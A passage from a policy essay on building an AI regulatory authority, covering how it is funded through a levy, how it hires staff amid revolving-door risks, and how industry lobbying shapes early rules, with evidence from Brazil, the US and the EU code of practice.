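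Suppose that six large developers pay the R$120 million in proportion to their revenue in the country, and that the largest accounts for a third. The largest pays R$40 million and the other five pay R$16 million each. If the largest firm contests its bill in court or leaves the country, the authority loses enough money to employ 67 specialists. If the law makes the other five fill the gap, each one's bill rises to R$24 million, which gives them a reason to press the authority to settle with the missing firm. If the treasury fills it, ministers gain the leverage instead. R$40 million is trivial for a company that can afford to train a leading model, but staff drafting a rule that the firm disliked would know that their jobs depended on its payment.

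A reserve on the Latvian model would hold up to R$30 million, enough to replace the missing third for nine months. It would work better alongside a rule that firms must pay first and argue later, like Mexico's rule that judges could not suspend the telecommunications regulator's decisions during a lawsuit. The treasury could also collect the levy, so that a firm that withheld payment would owe the state, not its regulator. The Brazilian agencies show the danger of this arrangement, which is that the finance ministry can freeze the money. Greece and Portugal bar the use of certain regulatory fees for anything but the regulator, but such a ban doesn't prevent a freeze, so the law would also need to require the treasury to release the full sum on a fixed date.

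The levy could also apply to organizations that use high-risk systems. If 300 banks, hospitals and large employers paid half of the R$120 million, they would owe an average of R$200,000 each, and the largest developer's share would fall from a third to a sixth. The same reserve could then replace that developer's payments for eighteen months. Some of the new payers would lobby for lighter duties on themselves, but they would have as much right as the developers to ask how the authority was spending their money.

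## Hiring staff and managing moves to and from industry

An AI authority with a secure budget still has to find people who can do the work, and most of them work for the companies it will regulate or easily could. Someone who can judge whether a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is safe to release could usually earn more by helping to build one. If the authority recruits from developers, it may also take on their assumptions, and some recruits will own shares in their old employer. If it avoids such people, its staff may not notice when a developer leaves something out of a report on its own tests. The problem continues after hiring, because a few years of drafting and applying the rules make a specialist more useful to the companies that have to follow them.

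### How a career can affect a decision

The usual worry about the revolving door is that officials go easy on a company that might hire them later. This can happen without a deal, since an official who doesn't want to annoy a likely employer will behave much like one who has made a deal. Officials who expect nothing from an industry may still favour it because they learned the subject there. Shima, Ferreira and Grudzien Neto call this intellectual capture in *Governança institucional da ANATEL e o fenômeno da “porta giratória”*, a study of Brazil's telecommunications agency, Anatel. An engineer who spent years testing models at one developer may see that company's procedure as the obvious way to do an audit.

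Loyalty to former colleagues can have the same effect, and so can money. All the regulators that answered a 2021 survey restricted their staff's shareholdings in the sector, but 51 per cent allowed them under conditions, according to the OECD's *Human resources*. An AI authority would probably need a stricter rule, because shares held by a former employee of an AI developer can be worth many years of public salary.

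Experience in industry also has benefits. One study of public purchasing found that officials who had worked for private companies got better terms than those who hadn't. The hope of a later job may also make officials stricter, if they want to show employers how good they are. Economists call this the schooling hypothesis, and *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) lists several studies that support it. One found that law firms that defended companies against the SEC, the American securities regulator, tended to hire its tougher lawyers.

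Which effect is stronger probably depends on the job the employer is filling. A developer hiring someone to find flaws in its models before release has reason to choose the evaluator who found the most flaws while working at the authority, but a developer hiring for government relations may prefer an official who never caused trouble.

### Where Brazil's regulators went next

The careers of Brazilian regulators are among the best documented outside the United States. Scheffer, Pastor-Valero and colleagues (2020), in *Revolving doors and conflicts of interest in health regulatory agencies in Brazil*, traced the careers of the 36 people who served between 1999 and 2018 as directors of Anvisa, which regulates medicines and food, or ANS, which regulates private health insurance. They took the directors' earlier jobs from CVs published by the Senate, searched professional networking sites for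 later ones, and checked these against employers' records.

Of the 36 directors, 20 worked in the public sector both before and after their terms, 11 came from the public sector and left for private employers, and five came from private employers and went back to them. So 16, or 44 per cent, went on to work in the private health sector or advise it. One former Anvisa director had authorised a multinational company's medicines and pesticides, and nearly a year after leaving took charge of regulatory policy at the same company. The six-month wait that Brazilian law now requires would not have prevented this. Scheffer and colleagues did not examine whether the authorisations were wrong, and they say their design cannot show cause.

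Shima and colleagues classified the 27 people appointed to Anatel's board between 1997 and 2021. Of the 22 who had left, five took senior jobs at companies Anatel regulated and four set up consultancies serving the industry, a total of 41 per cent. One member joined in 1997 and resigned the next year to become a vice-president of Intelsat, a satellite company Anatel supervised.

Anatel's first board consisted mostly of engineers from the communications ministry and Telebrás, the state telephone group that the government was about to sell. Shima and colleagues write that all of them later took senior jobs at regulated companies, although their appendix lists one as a professor and consultant. Between 2005 and 2015, eight of the 11 appointees were political, meaning they had recently held an elected, party, union or discretionary government post, and they mostly returned to government jobs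 of that kind. In 2018 presidents began choosing Anatel's career staff, who held three of the five seats when the study ended.

Shima and colleagues call the early moves economic capture and the later ones political capture. These labels go beyond the evidence, because the researchers deliberately left the board's decisions out of the study. The early moves also have an innocent explanation. After the government sold Telebrás, an engineer who wanted to keep working in telecommunications had few possible employers except the private companies that Anatel regulated.

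Two studies cover more agencies and seem to disagree about how often regulators move to industry. *Agências reguladoras independentes?* (Vieira, 2015), a dissertation on ten federal agencies, found that most regulators came from the public service. Its Portuguese abstract reports that a good part of them then went to private companies in the sector, while the English version says "most" did. *Quo Vadis?* (Peci, Santos and Araújo, 2022), co-written by Vieira's supervisor, Alketa Peci, studied 117 board members using sequence analysis, which groups people who held similar jobs in a similar order. It identified five typical career paths and found that most regulators did not move between the public and private sectors, though they still benefited from having served, probably by getting better positions within the state.

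The results conflict less than they appear to, because most directors in the health and telecommunications studies didn't go to industry either. Some of the remaining difference comes from what each study counted. Shima and colleagues treated a consultancy as a move to industry, while sequence analysis compares whole careers, so a director who spent twenty years in ministries and two as a consultant may look much like a lifelong official. The samples are also small, so each former Anatel board member accounts for 4.5 percentage points. Sectors also differ in how many private jobs they offer. Insurers, hospitals and drug companies can hire many former health regulators, while someone who regulated river use has fewer companies to join.

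An AI authority would resemble the early Anatel more than the average Brazilian agency. Governments own few organisations that build frontier models, so specialists who want to stay close to the technology will usually have to leave the public sector.

### Studies that observe the decisions

The Brazilian studies show where regulators went, but not whether the prospect of going there changed what they did. A board votes together on a modest number of varied cases, so it is hard to say how a director with no hope of a private job would have voted.

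In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) tested whether officials favour prospective employers by studying the US patent office. The office suits this test because each examiner decides many similar applications, which specialised units assign to their examiners more or less at random. Most inventors apply through law firms, which like to hire former examiners. After two years at the office, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent lawyer can earn up to $160,000.

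Tabakovic and Wollmann linked more than a million patent applications to the examiner who decided them, the law firm that filed them and the firm, if any, that later employed the examiner. They then compared how the same examiner treated a future employer and other firms, allowing for how often each firm usually succeeded. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. That is an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate, in a sample where 63 per cent of applications succeeded.

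Further tests make it less likely that the hiring firms simply filed better applications or that the examiners had grown to like them. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later inventors, which suggests that the patents were weaker. Examiners were also lenient towards firms that never hired them but had offices in the same postcode as the firm that did, and they were most lenient in years when firms were hiring heavily. Those who later left for law firms were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this implies explicit deals.

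Kalmenovitz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from pay records. American law bars senior federal officials from contacting their former agency on anyone's behalf for a year after they leave, and it defines "senior" by basic salary, with a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. At 33 agencies, an unusual number of staff earned just under the threshold. The researchers estimate that 49 per cent of staff at these agencies gave up an average of 7.4 per cent of their pay to stay exempt from the ban. These agencies also wrote fewer rules than others, and their rules cost companies less to follow.

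The SEC is a cleaner test because it was exempt from the restriction until 2013. Its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, who now had fewer job options outside the agency, brought more enforcement actions than before. This is hard to reconcile with the schooling hypothesis, although earlier studies of bank examiners found little sign of capture.

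Neither study applies directly to an AI authority, which might issue a handful of important decisions a year about a handful of companies, too few to detect a difference of ten percentage points. A patent examiner can also seek work at hundreds of law firms, while a specialist in frontier models has perhaps a dozen large developers to choose from. If the authority's staff were lenient toward every plausible employer, as patent examiners were, they could be lenient toward nearly the whole industry.

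### Permission to hire

A regulator can't choose between candidates from industry and elsewhere if a ministry won't let it hire. According to the OECD, 7 of 16 regulators surveyed in Latin America and the Caribbean needed a ministry's approval before recruiting. Brazil and Peru required approval for every regulator in the survey, while Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico did not. In the larger 2021 sample, 29 per cent of regulators needed approval from an outside body.

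Requiring government approval for new posts can be a reasonable check on spending, but it also lets a government quietly weaken a regulator. A minister who disliked strict AI audits could approve posts for lawyers and refuse them for engineers, and the authority would then have to rely on developers' own tests. One regulator told the OECD that a hiring freeze, imposed to cut public spending, had blocked almost all new hiring for eleven years.

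Authorised posts also go unfilled. Only four of Brazil's eleven federal regulatory agencies ever ended a year with at least 80 per cent of posts filled in every career grade, according to *Agências reguladoras federais e a efetiva implementação de suas carreiras*. At three agencies, no career grade ever passed that mark. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Can Regulators Do More with Less?* adds that the agencies' workforce shrank over the past decade while their duties grew.

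Even regulators that are free to hire struggle to find qualified staff. In the 2021 survey, only 28 per cent could recruit enough for all their positions, and shortages were most common in computing and data science. An AI authority will face stronger competition for these specialists than electricity and telephone regulators did, because it will compete with the companies that value them most rather than with utilities.

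### Staffing the AI authorities

The European Commission's AI Office has the widest powers over general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand access to them. Two days earlier, the EU had presented the new team as a way to rein in AI companies worldwide, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

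In September AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission to raise the unit's staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. The Czech site expected such a small team to act mainly on complaints, which would favour developers whose customers and rivals can't see what is wrong with their models. Reaching 160 would mean hiring 124 more people. If staff left at 10 per cent a year, the average in the OECD survey, the unit would also have to replace about 40 leavers over four years. Very few people have evaluated frontier models professionally, so many of the recruits would have to come from developers or learn on the job.

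Britain's AI Security Institute and its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models but don't write binding rules. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It attracted them partly by paying an allowance on top of civil-service salaries, which brought pay for its most senior technical posts to about £145,000. American developers were then advertising base salaries of $300,000 or more for research engineers, plus shares.

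People have moved both ways between AI companies and the institutes. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to lead research at the British institute, and Jade Leung left OpenAI and became its chief technology officer. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Under her, the institute had announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day in August 2024. Her move alone is not evidence of capture. Hiring people with industry experience probably gave both institutes skills they couldn't have found elsewhere in government. Moves in either direction would be riskier at an authority that decided what an audit must contain.

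### Rules for leaving and reasons to stay

The most common remedy is a cooling-off period, which varies by country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*, American law mostly restricts what former officials do, especially contact with their old colleagues. A former SEC lawyer above the salary threshold can't attend a meeting with the agency during the first year, but can tell a new employer's lawyers what to say there. Brazil bars former directors of its agencies from working in the regulated sector at all for six months, and pays them while they wait.

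The evidence for cooling-off periods is modest. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated with an economic model that extending the American ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent, while abolishing it would raise them by 1.7 and 0.2 per cent respectively. The effects are small partly because staff can escape the ban by accepting lower pay. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* reports that congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law restricted lobbying by those above a salary threshold. An AI law should therefore define who must wait by the work they did, such as drafting a rule or leading an evaluation.

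Whether junior staff have to wait before moving to industry also matters. The OECD favours lighter limits for them, and in its survey 48 per cent of regulators restricted senior managers' later jobs, while only 27 per cent restricted those of more junior staff. But the patent examiners who left for law firms were mostly junior staff with a few years' experience, and their superiors had little time to check their work. In a small AI authority, a junior evaluator might write the test that a model has to pass.

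A long ban on taking industry jobs after leaving the regulator would drive away good candidates, and the courts might not accept it. Mexico's 2019 austerity law barred senior officials for ten years from joining companies they had regulated, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2022. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their findings don't by themselves justify limits on later employment, since the prospect of a private-sector job may attract talented people and make them work harder.

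Paying people while they wait makes the waiting period less of a deterrent, and it is cheap. If 20 of the 200 specialists in the earlier example of an authority left each year and all went to developers, six months' pay for each would cost R$2.7 million, or about 2 per cent of the authority's budget. A full year would cost R$5.5 million. The payment would be small compared with a developer's salary, so it would have to come with a ban on any work for a regulated company, as in Brazil.

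Disclosure rules would cost even less. The authority could require staff to report job discussions with a regulated company and withdraw from decisions about it. The patent study suggests that these rules would apply too late, because examiners favoured firms they only had a chance of joining. A public record of who worked on each decision, and where they went afterwards, would be more useful. Scheffer and colleagues had to piece careers together from networking sites, and such a record would make it much easier for outsiders to notice a pattern.

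Secondments bring in expertise quickly, and 44 per cent of the regulators in the OECD survey exchanged staff with other domestic bodies, in some cases with the industry. Secondees from a developer expect to return to it, so they have a conflict of interest from their first day. They could explain how a training run works, but they shouldn't draft the definition of "high-risk". Universities, other regulators and foreign testing institutes are safer sources of secondees, though building a staff this way can be slow, as it was for Brazil's data protection authority.

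Higher pay helps with recruitment more clearly than with retention. Among regulators bound by government pay scales, 61 per cent reported paying less than the industry, compared with 37 per cent of those free to set their own pay. The regulators bound by pay scales also said more often that pay made it hard to find skilled staff, yet staff turnover did not differ significantly between the two groups. A special scale like the British allowance can persuade people who already want to do public work to join a regulator, but it can't make their salaries competitive with a developer's, so it won't remove the temptation to leave.

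A permanent career in the authority may do more, because it gives people somewhere to go other than industry. In the health agencies, 15 of the 18 directors who were career officials stayed in the public sector after their terms, compared with 5 of the other 18. The career officials had a secure post to return to, though people who choose such careers may also be less interested in private jobs. Because AI changes so quickly, permanent staff would need to keep updating their knowledge, and the authority could give them paid time at universities or foreign institutes to do so. A new authority would have no permanent staff at first, so it would have to begin with outsiders on fixed contracts, under the strictest of these leaving rules, who would train the permanent staff while writing the first definitions.

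## Consulting on the first rules

Once an AI authority has staff, it can start writing the rules that the statute left open. Its staff won't know at first what an outside team could learn from a week inside a developer's systems, or what that week would cost the developer, so they have to ask. Most countries require them to publish a draft and invite comments from anyone. But a company has many chances to influence a rule before the draft appears, and a few more after the final text, and the law usually covers those periods much less well.

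### One rule from agenda to final text

To define "audit", for example, the authority will normally put the rule on an agenda, assess the impact of the options, publish a draft, take comments, reply to them and adopt a final text.

The agenda lists the rules that the authority plans to write over the next year or two. Few people outside the industry read it. A company that would rather not face audits can suggest that the authority start with something more urgent, such as labels on AI-generated images, and it may be right. Susan Yackee, a political scientist, examined lobbying before the draft in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012). (Ex parte contacts are meetings, calls and letters outside the formal procedure.) She argued that groups sometimes get their ideas into a proposal and sometimes keep a proposal from appearing at all, in which case there is no text for anyone to comment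 on.

The impact assessment compares the options, which might be a questionnaire, an outside team that tests the model as a customer would, and an outside team with access to the model's inner workings. The staff need to estimate the cost of each, and developers hold most of the figures. If the largest developer writes that access to the inner workings would delay every release by three months, and nobody at the authority can check this, the staff may drop that option as disproportionate. The public then sees a draft that requires testing without that access, and most of the comments concern its details. Developers can influence the rules with the least effort during the assessment, because a single emailed estimate can remove an option that hundreds of later comments won't bring back. This influence is also hard to see unless the authority publishes the assessment with the source of each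 figure.

American courts have given agencies a further reason to settle rules early. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, explains that a court may make an agency restart the process if its final rule departs too far from the draft. The agency therefore wants the draft to be nearly final, so it first talks to the parties who know most and are most likely to sue. It generally has to log only the contacts that take place after it publishes the draft. Wagner quotes Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who compared the comment procedure to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that in real life happens elsewhere.

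She and two colleagues later measured how lopsided the early stage can be. Wagner, Barnes and Peters's *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), a study of the EPA's limits on toxic air pollutants, found that industry had more than a hundred times as many recorded contacts with the agency as public-interest groups did before the draft rules were published. Some imbalance is unavoidable because factories emit the pollutants and hold the data on them. An AI authority would depend on developers for data in the same way.

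The comment period is the most visible step and probably the hardest to influence, since a company has to put its case in writing where rivals and journalists can read it. Adoption is less open than it looks if another office must approve the text. In the United States, the White House budget office reviews important rules, and lobbyists can ask for meetings there. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but the same did not hold for public-interest groups. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway* suggests that the result adds to the evidence that the office is fundamentally deregulatory. However, lobbyists may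 also turn up where a rule is already likely to change. Even so, a ministry with the right to approve an AI authority's rules would give companies a second place to argue a case they had lost.

Bargaining continues after a rule is adopted. Cary Coglianese, whom Wagner cites, found that 35 per cent of the significant rules under two American environmental statutes were challenged in court. The challengers voluntarily dropped nearly half of the cases, which suggests that many ended in a settlement. One trade association's lawyer told Coglianese that the association filed some suits only to renegotiate the rule. An agency can't change the text of a rule without consulting again, but it can issue guidance on how to read it. An audit rule could survive a lawsuit unchanged while the agency quietly issued guidance that counted a two-day remote session as an audit.

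### What comments change

The best-known evidence that public comment favours business comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006). They studied more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments, comparing what commenters asked for with what changed between the draft and the final rule. Business commenters had an important influence on the final text, but other commenters did not. Business had more influence on rules where it submitted a larger share of the comments.

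Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias, and this one covers only a few dozen rules from the 1990s. Business comments may also have been better, or have pointed out real mistakes in the drafts, in which case the public gained from the changes. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study shows that policy moved as business had asked, but not that the public lost by it.

Interest groups also seem to have less influence on rules when Congress is paying attention. Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, found this in a study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, but found no such effect for attention from the President. Legislative committees might therefore protect an AI authority's definitions by asking about them, although a committee can also ask on a company's behalf.

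Counting how often an agency mentions a comment is a poor way to measure influence. Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 American rules, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises, found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited the comments of wealthy groups to reject them. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court.

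Wagner worries about the amount of material companies submit. A company that doesn't raise an objection during the comment period usually can't raise it in court later, so its lawyers raise everything, and the agency has to consider all of it. Groups with less money can't keep up with the growing file and stop taking part, which leaves officials arguing with the side that can afford to continue. Wagner calls this information capture, meaning the use of excessive information to gain control over a rule. She thinks it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so they would not call the unintended version capture, but the public would get the same rule.

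*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, posted in November 2026, looked for signs of this in American AI policy. Four University of Washington researchers found 40 federal consultations on AI, run by ten agencies, that had led to some government response. The consultations drew 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the researchers removed submissions shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and supplementary attachments. A language model then extracted every source cited in the comments, and the researchers checked its work against documents they had coded by hand. They compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length, organisation and consultation.

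| Who commented | Sources cited per comment (business = 1) | Research articles cited (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, most of them websites. The researchers had expected companies to cite their own work more than other organisations cited theirs, but found no reliable difference. Over half of the 779 commenting organisations cited themselves, and 38 of these accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it had not been peer reviewed at the time, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

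The researchers conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. That seems right, but the result is narrow. The information that gives a developer its advantage (how its model behaved in unreleased tests, what an audit would cost) has no public source to cite. The researchers also set aside attachments, where a company would put a long technical report. An average of 67 substantial comments per consultation is modest. Many of these consultations were requests for information and few have produced binding rules, so companies had little reason yet to build a record for a lawsuit. If developers do hold an information advantage, they probably use it in the meetings before the draft, which the study did not cover.

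### Brazil's agencies law

Brazil's Law 13,848 of 2019 requires federal regulatory agencies to publish a regulatory agenda and to assess the impact of any rule of general interest before adopting or changing it. The agency must open the draft to comment for at least 45 days and publish the studies and data behind it, except for confidential material. It has ten working days after the consultation closes to publish the suggestions, and 30 working days after the board's decision to publish its position on them. The board must meet in public. The law now also covers the data protection authority, because it has become a regulatory agency.

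On paper, this covers an earlier stage than the American procedure does, because the impact assessment and its evidence must be published with the draft. The developer's estimate of a three-month delay would be part of the file. But the exception for confidential material is wide enough to matter, because a developer will regard the cost and duration of its tests as trade secrets. The law also barely covers conversations before the assessment.

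*Reforming the regulatory reform* compared the 11 federal agencies' practice before the law with their practice about a year after it, using a structured questionnaire given to one senior official at each agency in September and October 2020. Before the law, ten of the 11 agencies had published an agenda and carried out impact assessments, and ten had held public hearings, though only four had written hearings into their own regulations. So the law mainly made existing practices uniform and compulsory.

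Impact assessment was the weakest point. Eight agencies still had no rules of their own on how to carry one out, and the board gave its view on every assessment at only six. If a board doesn't discuss the assessment, its voting members may never learn of an option that staff dropped early.

The study relies on one insider per agency, who had an interest in presenting the agency well. It also counts only procedures, so it can't show who took part in the consultations or whose proposals the agencies accepted. Anyone willing to go agency by agency could work this out, because the law obliges agencies to publish both the suggestions and their replies. An AI authority could make this easier by recording, from its first consultation, who asked for what and whether they got it.

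Participation in Latin American AI policy appears to have been uneven. A summary published by LACNIC, the region's internet address registry, describes an imbalance between sectors in the work of the jurists who drafted Brazil's AI bill, and reports that critics of the Senate's hearings thought civil society had little effect on the text. Chile's working groups on its bill had many participants, but their advice was not binding and business had a prominent role. AlSur, a network of digital-rights groups, judged effective participation by civil society in Peru, Mexico and Colombia to be "null", according to OBSERVACOM's *A comprehensive analysis by AlSur examines Latin America's AI regulation efforts*. These judgements come largely from people who wanted more influence than they had, and they concern legislation, where votes and party bargains decide more than they do inside an agency.

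### Technology firms and Latin American officials

The largest attempt to record the industry's contacts with officials is The Invisible Hand of Big Tech, a journalistic project led by the Brazilian outlet Agência Pública and the Latin American Center for Investigative Journalism (CLIP) with 15 other organisations. *How Big Tech's 'Invisible Hand' Reaches Latin American Regulators* (Peñarredonda, Ronderos and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,977 contacts, called "influence actions", across the EU and ten countries, most of them from 2019 to mid-2025. The journalists built the database from public records, freedom-of-information requests, social media and interviews. It links 1,516 direct or indirect industry representatives with 2,508 public officials, from ministers to the heads of schools and hospitals.

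A total like this can't show how much influence the companies had. It averages only about 40 contacts a year for each jurisdiction, yet a single lobbyist for the Latin American Internet Association (ALAI), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, visited Colombian members of congress 22 times in 15 months, so the journalists almost certainly missed most contacts. Countries with good transparency laws will also appear to have more lobbying than countries where nobody can obtain the records. Without a matching count for banks, trade unions or digital-rights groups, we can't tell whether technology companies get more access than others. A contact may also achieve nothing. ALAI argued for keeping a Brazilian rule that shielded platforms from liability for content until a judge ordered its removal, and organised a lunch for Brazilian authorities while the Supreme Court was considering the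 case, but the court ruled against the platforms in June 2025.

Ecuador passed a data protection law in 2021 and left the detail to regulations. Industry associations helped draft the first regulation, adopted in 2023, while other sectors had almost no input, according to Primicias, the Ecuadorian partner in the project. In 2024 ALAI's regional lobbyist, Pablo Nieto, met the head of the data protection authority, Fabrizio Peralta Díaz, to discuss specific regulatory issues. They met again in April 2025 at a conference ALAI organised in Mexico City. Peralta told the journalists that he had felt no pressure from ALAI or anyone else and that Nieto had asked only to be heard. ALAI said it communicates with governments through the usual formal channels.

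Both replies may be accurate. A regulator who listens to the one association that keeps coming back can come to share its view of the problem without being pressured. A comparison of the drafts would show whether the regulation moved toward what the associations wanted, but the reporting doesn't include one. The meetings with Peralta can't explain the 2023 text, because they came after it.

In Brazil, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington association whose members include Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI, had at least 11 meetings with the executive branch in 2023 and 2024. The journalists asked for minutes, but learned little more than that the office of the President's chief of staff had heard ITI's "points of attention" on the AI bill at one meeting. An ITI vice-president also told a Senate hearing that the bill should drop two articles on the rights of people affected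 by AI. She said the articles assumed significant risks to human rights throughout a system's life, and that this was not always the case. The Center for Information Policy Leadership, another Washington group whose members include technology companies, celebrated in its 2024 activity report that Brazilian legislators had adopted several of its recommendations.

A partner in the law firm that defends Meta before the data protection authority attended six of ITI's meetings as the association's consultant, three of them at the authority's offices. She described herself as an experienced professional who regularly speaks on these subjects. The firm said it had advised ITI for many years and cited professional confidentiality, but did not say whether it was also representing Meta at those meetings. ITI said it talks to governments around the world to promote policies that advance competition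 and innovation. The companies said in general statements that their contacts with policymakers follow the relevant rules.

CIVICUS's *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance* describes what the lobbying seems to have changed. The Senate's version left systems that recommend content off the high-risk list and dropped most references to "information integrity", after technology companies and opposition politicians had compared such language to censorship. Brazilian industry groups and data-centre executives also pushed for a weaker text. This case comes closer than most accusations to meeting Carpenter and Moss's conditions, because the earlier and later texts can be compared and the request for the change is documented. But the opposition senators had their own reasons to object, and the companies may only have given them arguments.

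A coalition of 51 academic and civil society organisations also campaigned against the lighter bill that the industry had preferred in 2021, and the bill then lost momentum. CIVICUS counts the Senate bill as a win for them. They are at a disadvantage in the routine work, though. Yasmin Curzi, a professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, told CIVICUS that the agencies are in Brasília while most civil society groups are in Rio, São Paulo and the north-east. Companies can afford to visit Brasília all the time.

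Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital-rights organisation, goes further, writing that corporate pressure, supported by the US government, weakened Brazil's bill and made it disappear from debate. That overstates the case, since the bill is still before the Chamber and stuck on several disputes, some of them unrelated to technology companies. In October the organisation published a study of Brazil, Colombia and Peru. According to its own summary, *Hacia dónde va la regulación de la IA en la región* finds that comprehensive proposals stall or shrink while governments pass piecemeal laws in reaction to events. Colombia fits this pattern. By September 2025 its congress had passed only one measure on AI, which raises the penalties for fraud committed with it. Rizzo (2026), in *Regulación de la IA en América Latina*, reports that the Derechos Digitales study blames the stalling on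 lobbying by large technology companies and geopolitical tension.

In Colombia, companies also fought the delegation itself. A bill on children's mental health would have required platforms to follow rules agreed with the communications regulator. It passed three of its four debates with little notice, but industry lobbying blocked the delegation at the end of 2024, according to Agência Pública's *How Big Tech weakened a rule meant to protect children's mental health* (2025). Some civil society groups had also objected that the bill gave the regulator too much power. Stopping the delegation in one vote was easier for the companies than contesting every rule that would have followed.

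### The EU's code of practice

The EU involved outsiders from the start in writing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act left the code's content open, and the Commission's AI Office ran the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts, which they published in November, December and March. The final text followed on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory has a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act.

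All participants could comment on each draft, but the developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission had announced these workshops in advance, explaining that the developers were the code's main addressees, and promised to share minutes with the other participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that civil society participants had mostly been in large online meetings where they could do little more than type questions and vote for other people's. When the Commission published the code, it stressed the independence of the experts and the input of more than 1,000 stakeholders. Neither point really answers the complaint, which was about the kind of access people had.

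Comparing the drafts shows what changed. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also sets out a procedure for identifying other risks, which requires developers to consider fundamental rights.

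One reasonable argument for the change is that other parts of the Act already cover discrimination in fields such as hiring and credit, where it does most of its damage. The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The final text requires independent outside evaluators for the most capable models, but it exempts a developer that can show its model is as safe as one already assessed, or that has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption will apply less often only if more evaluators become available, and developers have little interest in that happening.

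Some researchers have concluded that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and the record is consistent with that. Nobody can say which workshop produced which change, because the chairs published new drafts with general explanations and did not trace each amendment to a request. If they had, outsiders could have checked the Commission's defence of the process.

### Which remedies are worth having

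Publishing meetings takes little effort, and the Brazilian reporting shows that it works up to a point. The journalists knew about ITI's 11 meetings because Brazilian officials must publish their diaries, but they often got only a single sentence about the content. A useful register would name the client as well as the visitor, list any documents that changed hands and start on the day the regulator puts the rule on its agenda. Wagner hopes that a full log would also lead agencies and companies to contact each other more sparingly. But lobbyists can move the conversation to a conference, and a register could expose an imbalance, such as fifty visits from developers and two from trade unions, without correcting it.

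Paying public-interest groups to take part addresses the imbalance directly. In the earlier example of an authority with a budget of R$120 million, one specialist cost R$600,000 a year including overheads. Six specialists working for patients' groups, unions and consumer bodies would cost R$3.6 million, or 3 per cent of the budget. Deciding who chooses the groups is harder. The US Federal Trade Commission paid participants in its rulemaking in the 1970s, and critics complained that the money went mostly to groups that agreed with the agency's staff. California's utilities commission avoids some of this by paying afterwards, for contributions that made a substantial difference to a decision, and it charges the cost to the utilities. An AI authority could do the same but pay part of the money in advance, since small groups can't wait a year.

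There is little direct evidence that such funding changes rules. The best indirect evidence is Maraam Dwidar's research on American agencies, described in the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*. Dwidar found that agencies respond more to coalitions that represent different kinds of organisations. A hospital association, a nurses' union and a disability group that want the same audit requirement may therefore achieve more with one joint submission than with three separate ones.

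Requiring the authority to give reasons is a sound idea but easy to get wrong. If it must answer every comment, whoever sends the most comments sets its workload, and Love's results suggest that many of the answers will be written for judges. It would do better to justify each change to the text, by publishing the draft and final rule side by side and noting who asked for each change and why the staff agreed. It should do the same for options it dropped during the impact assessment. This would be less work, since a rule might attract thousands of comments but contain only thirty changes, and it would focus the explanations on what matters for capture.

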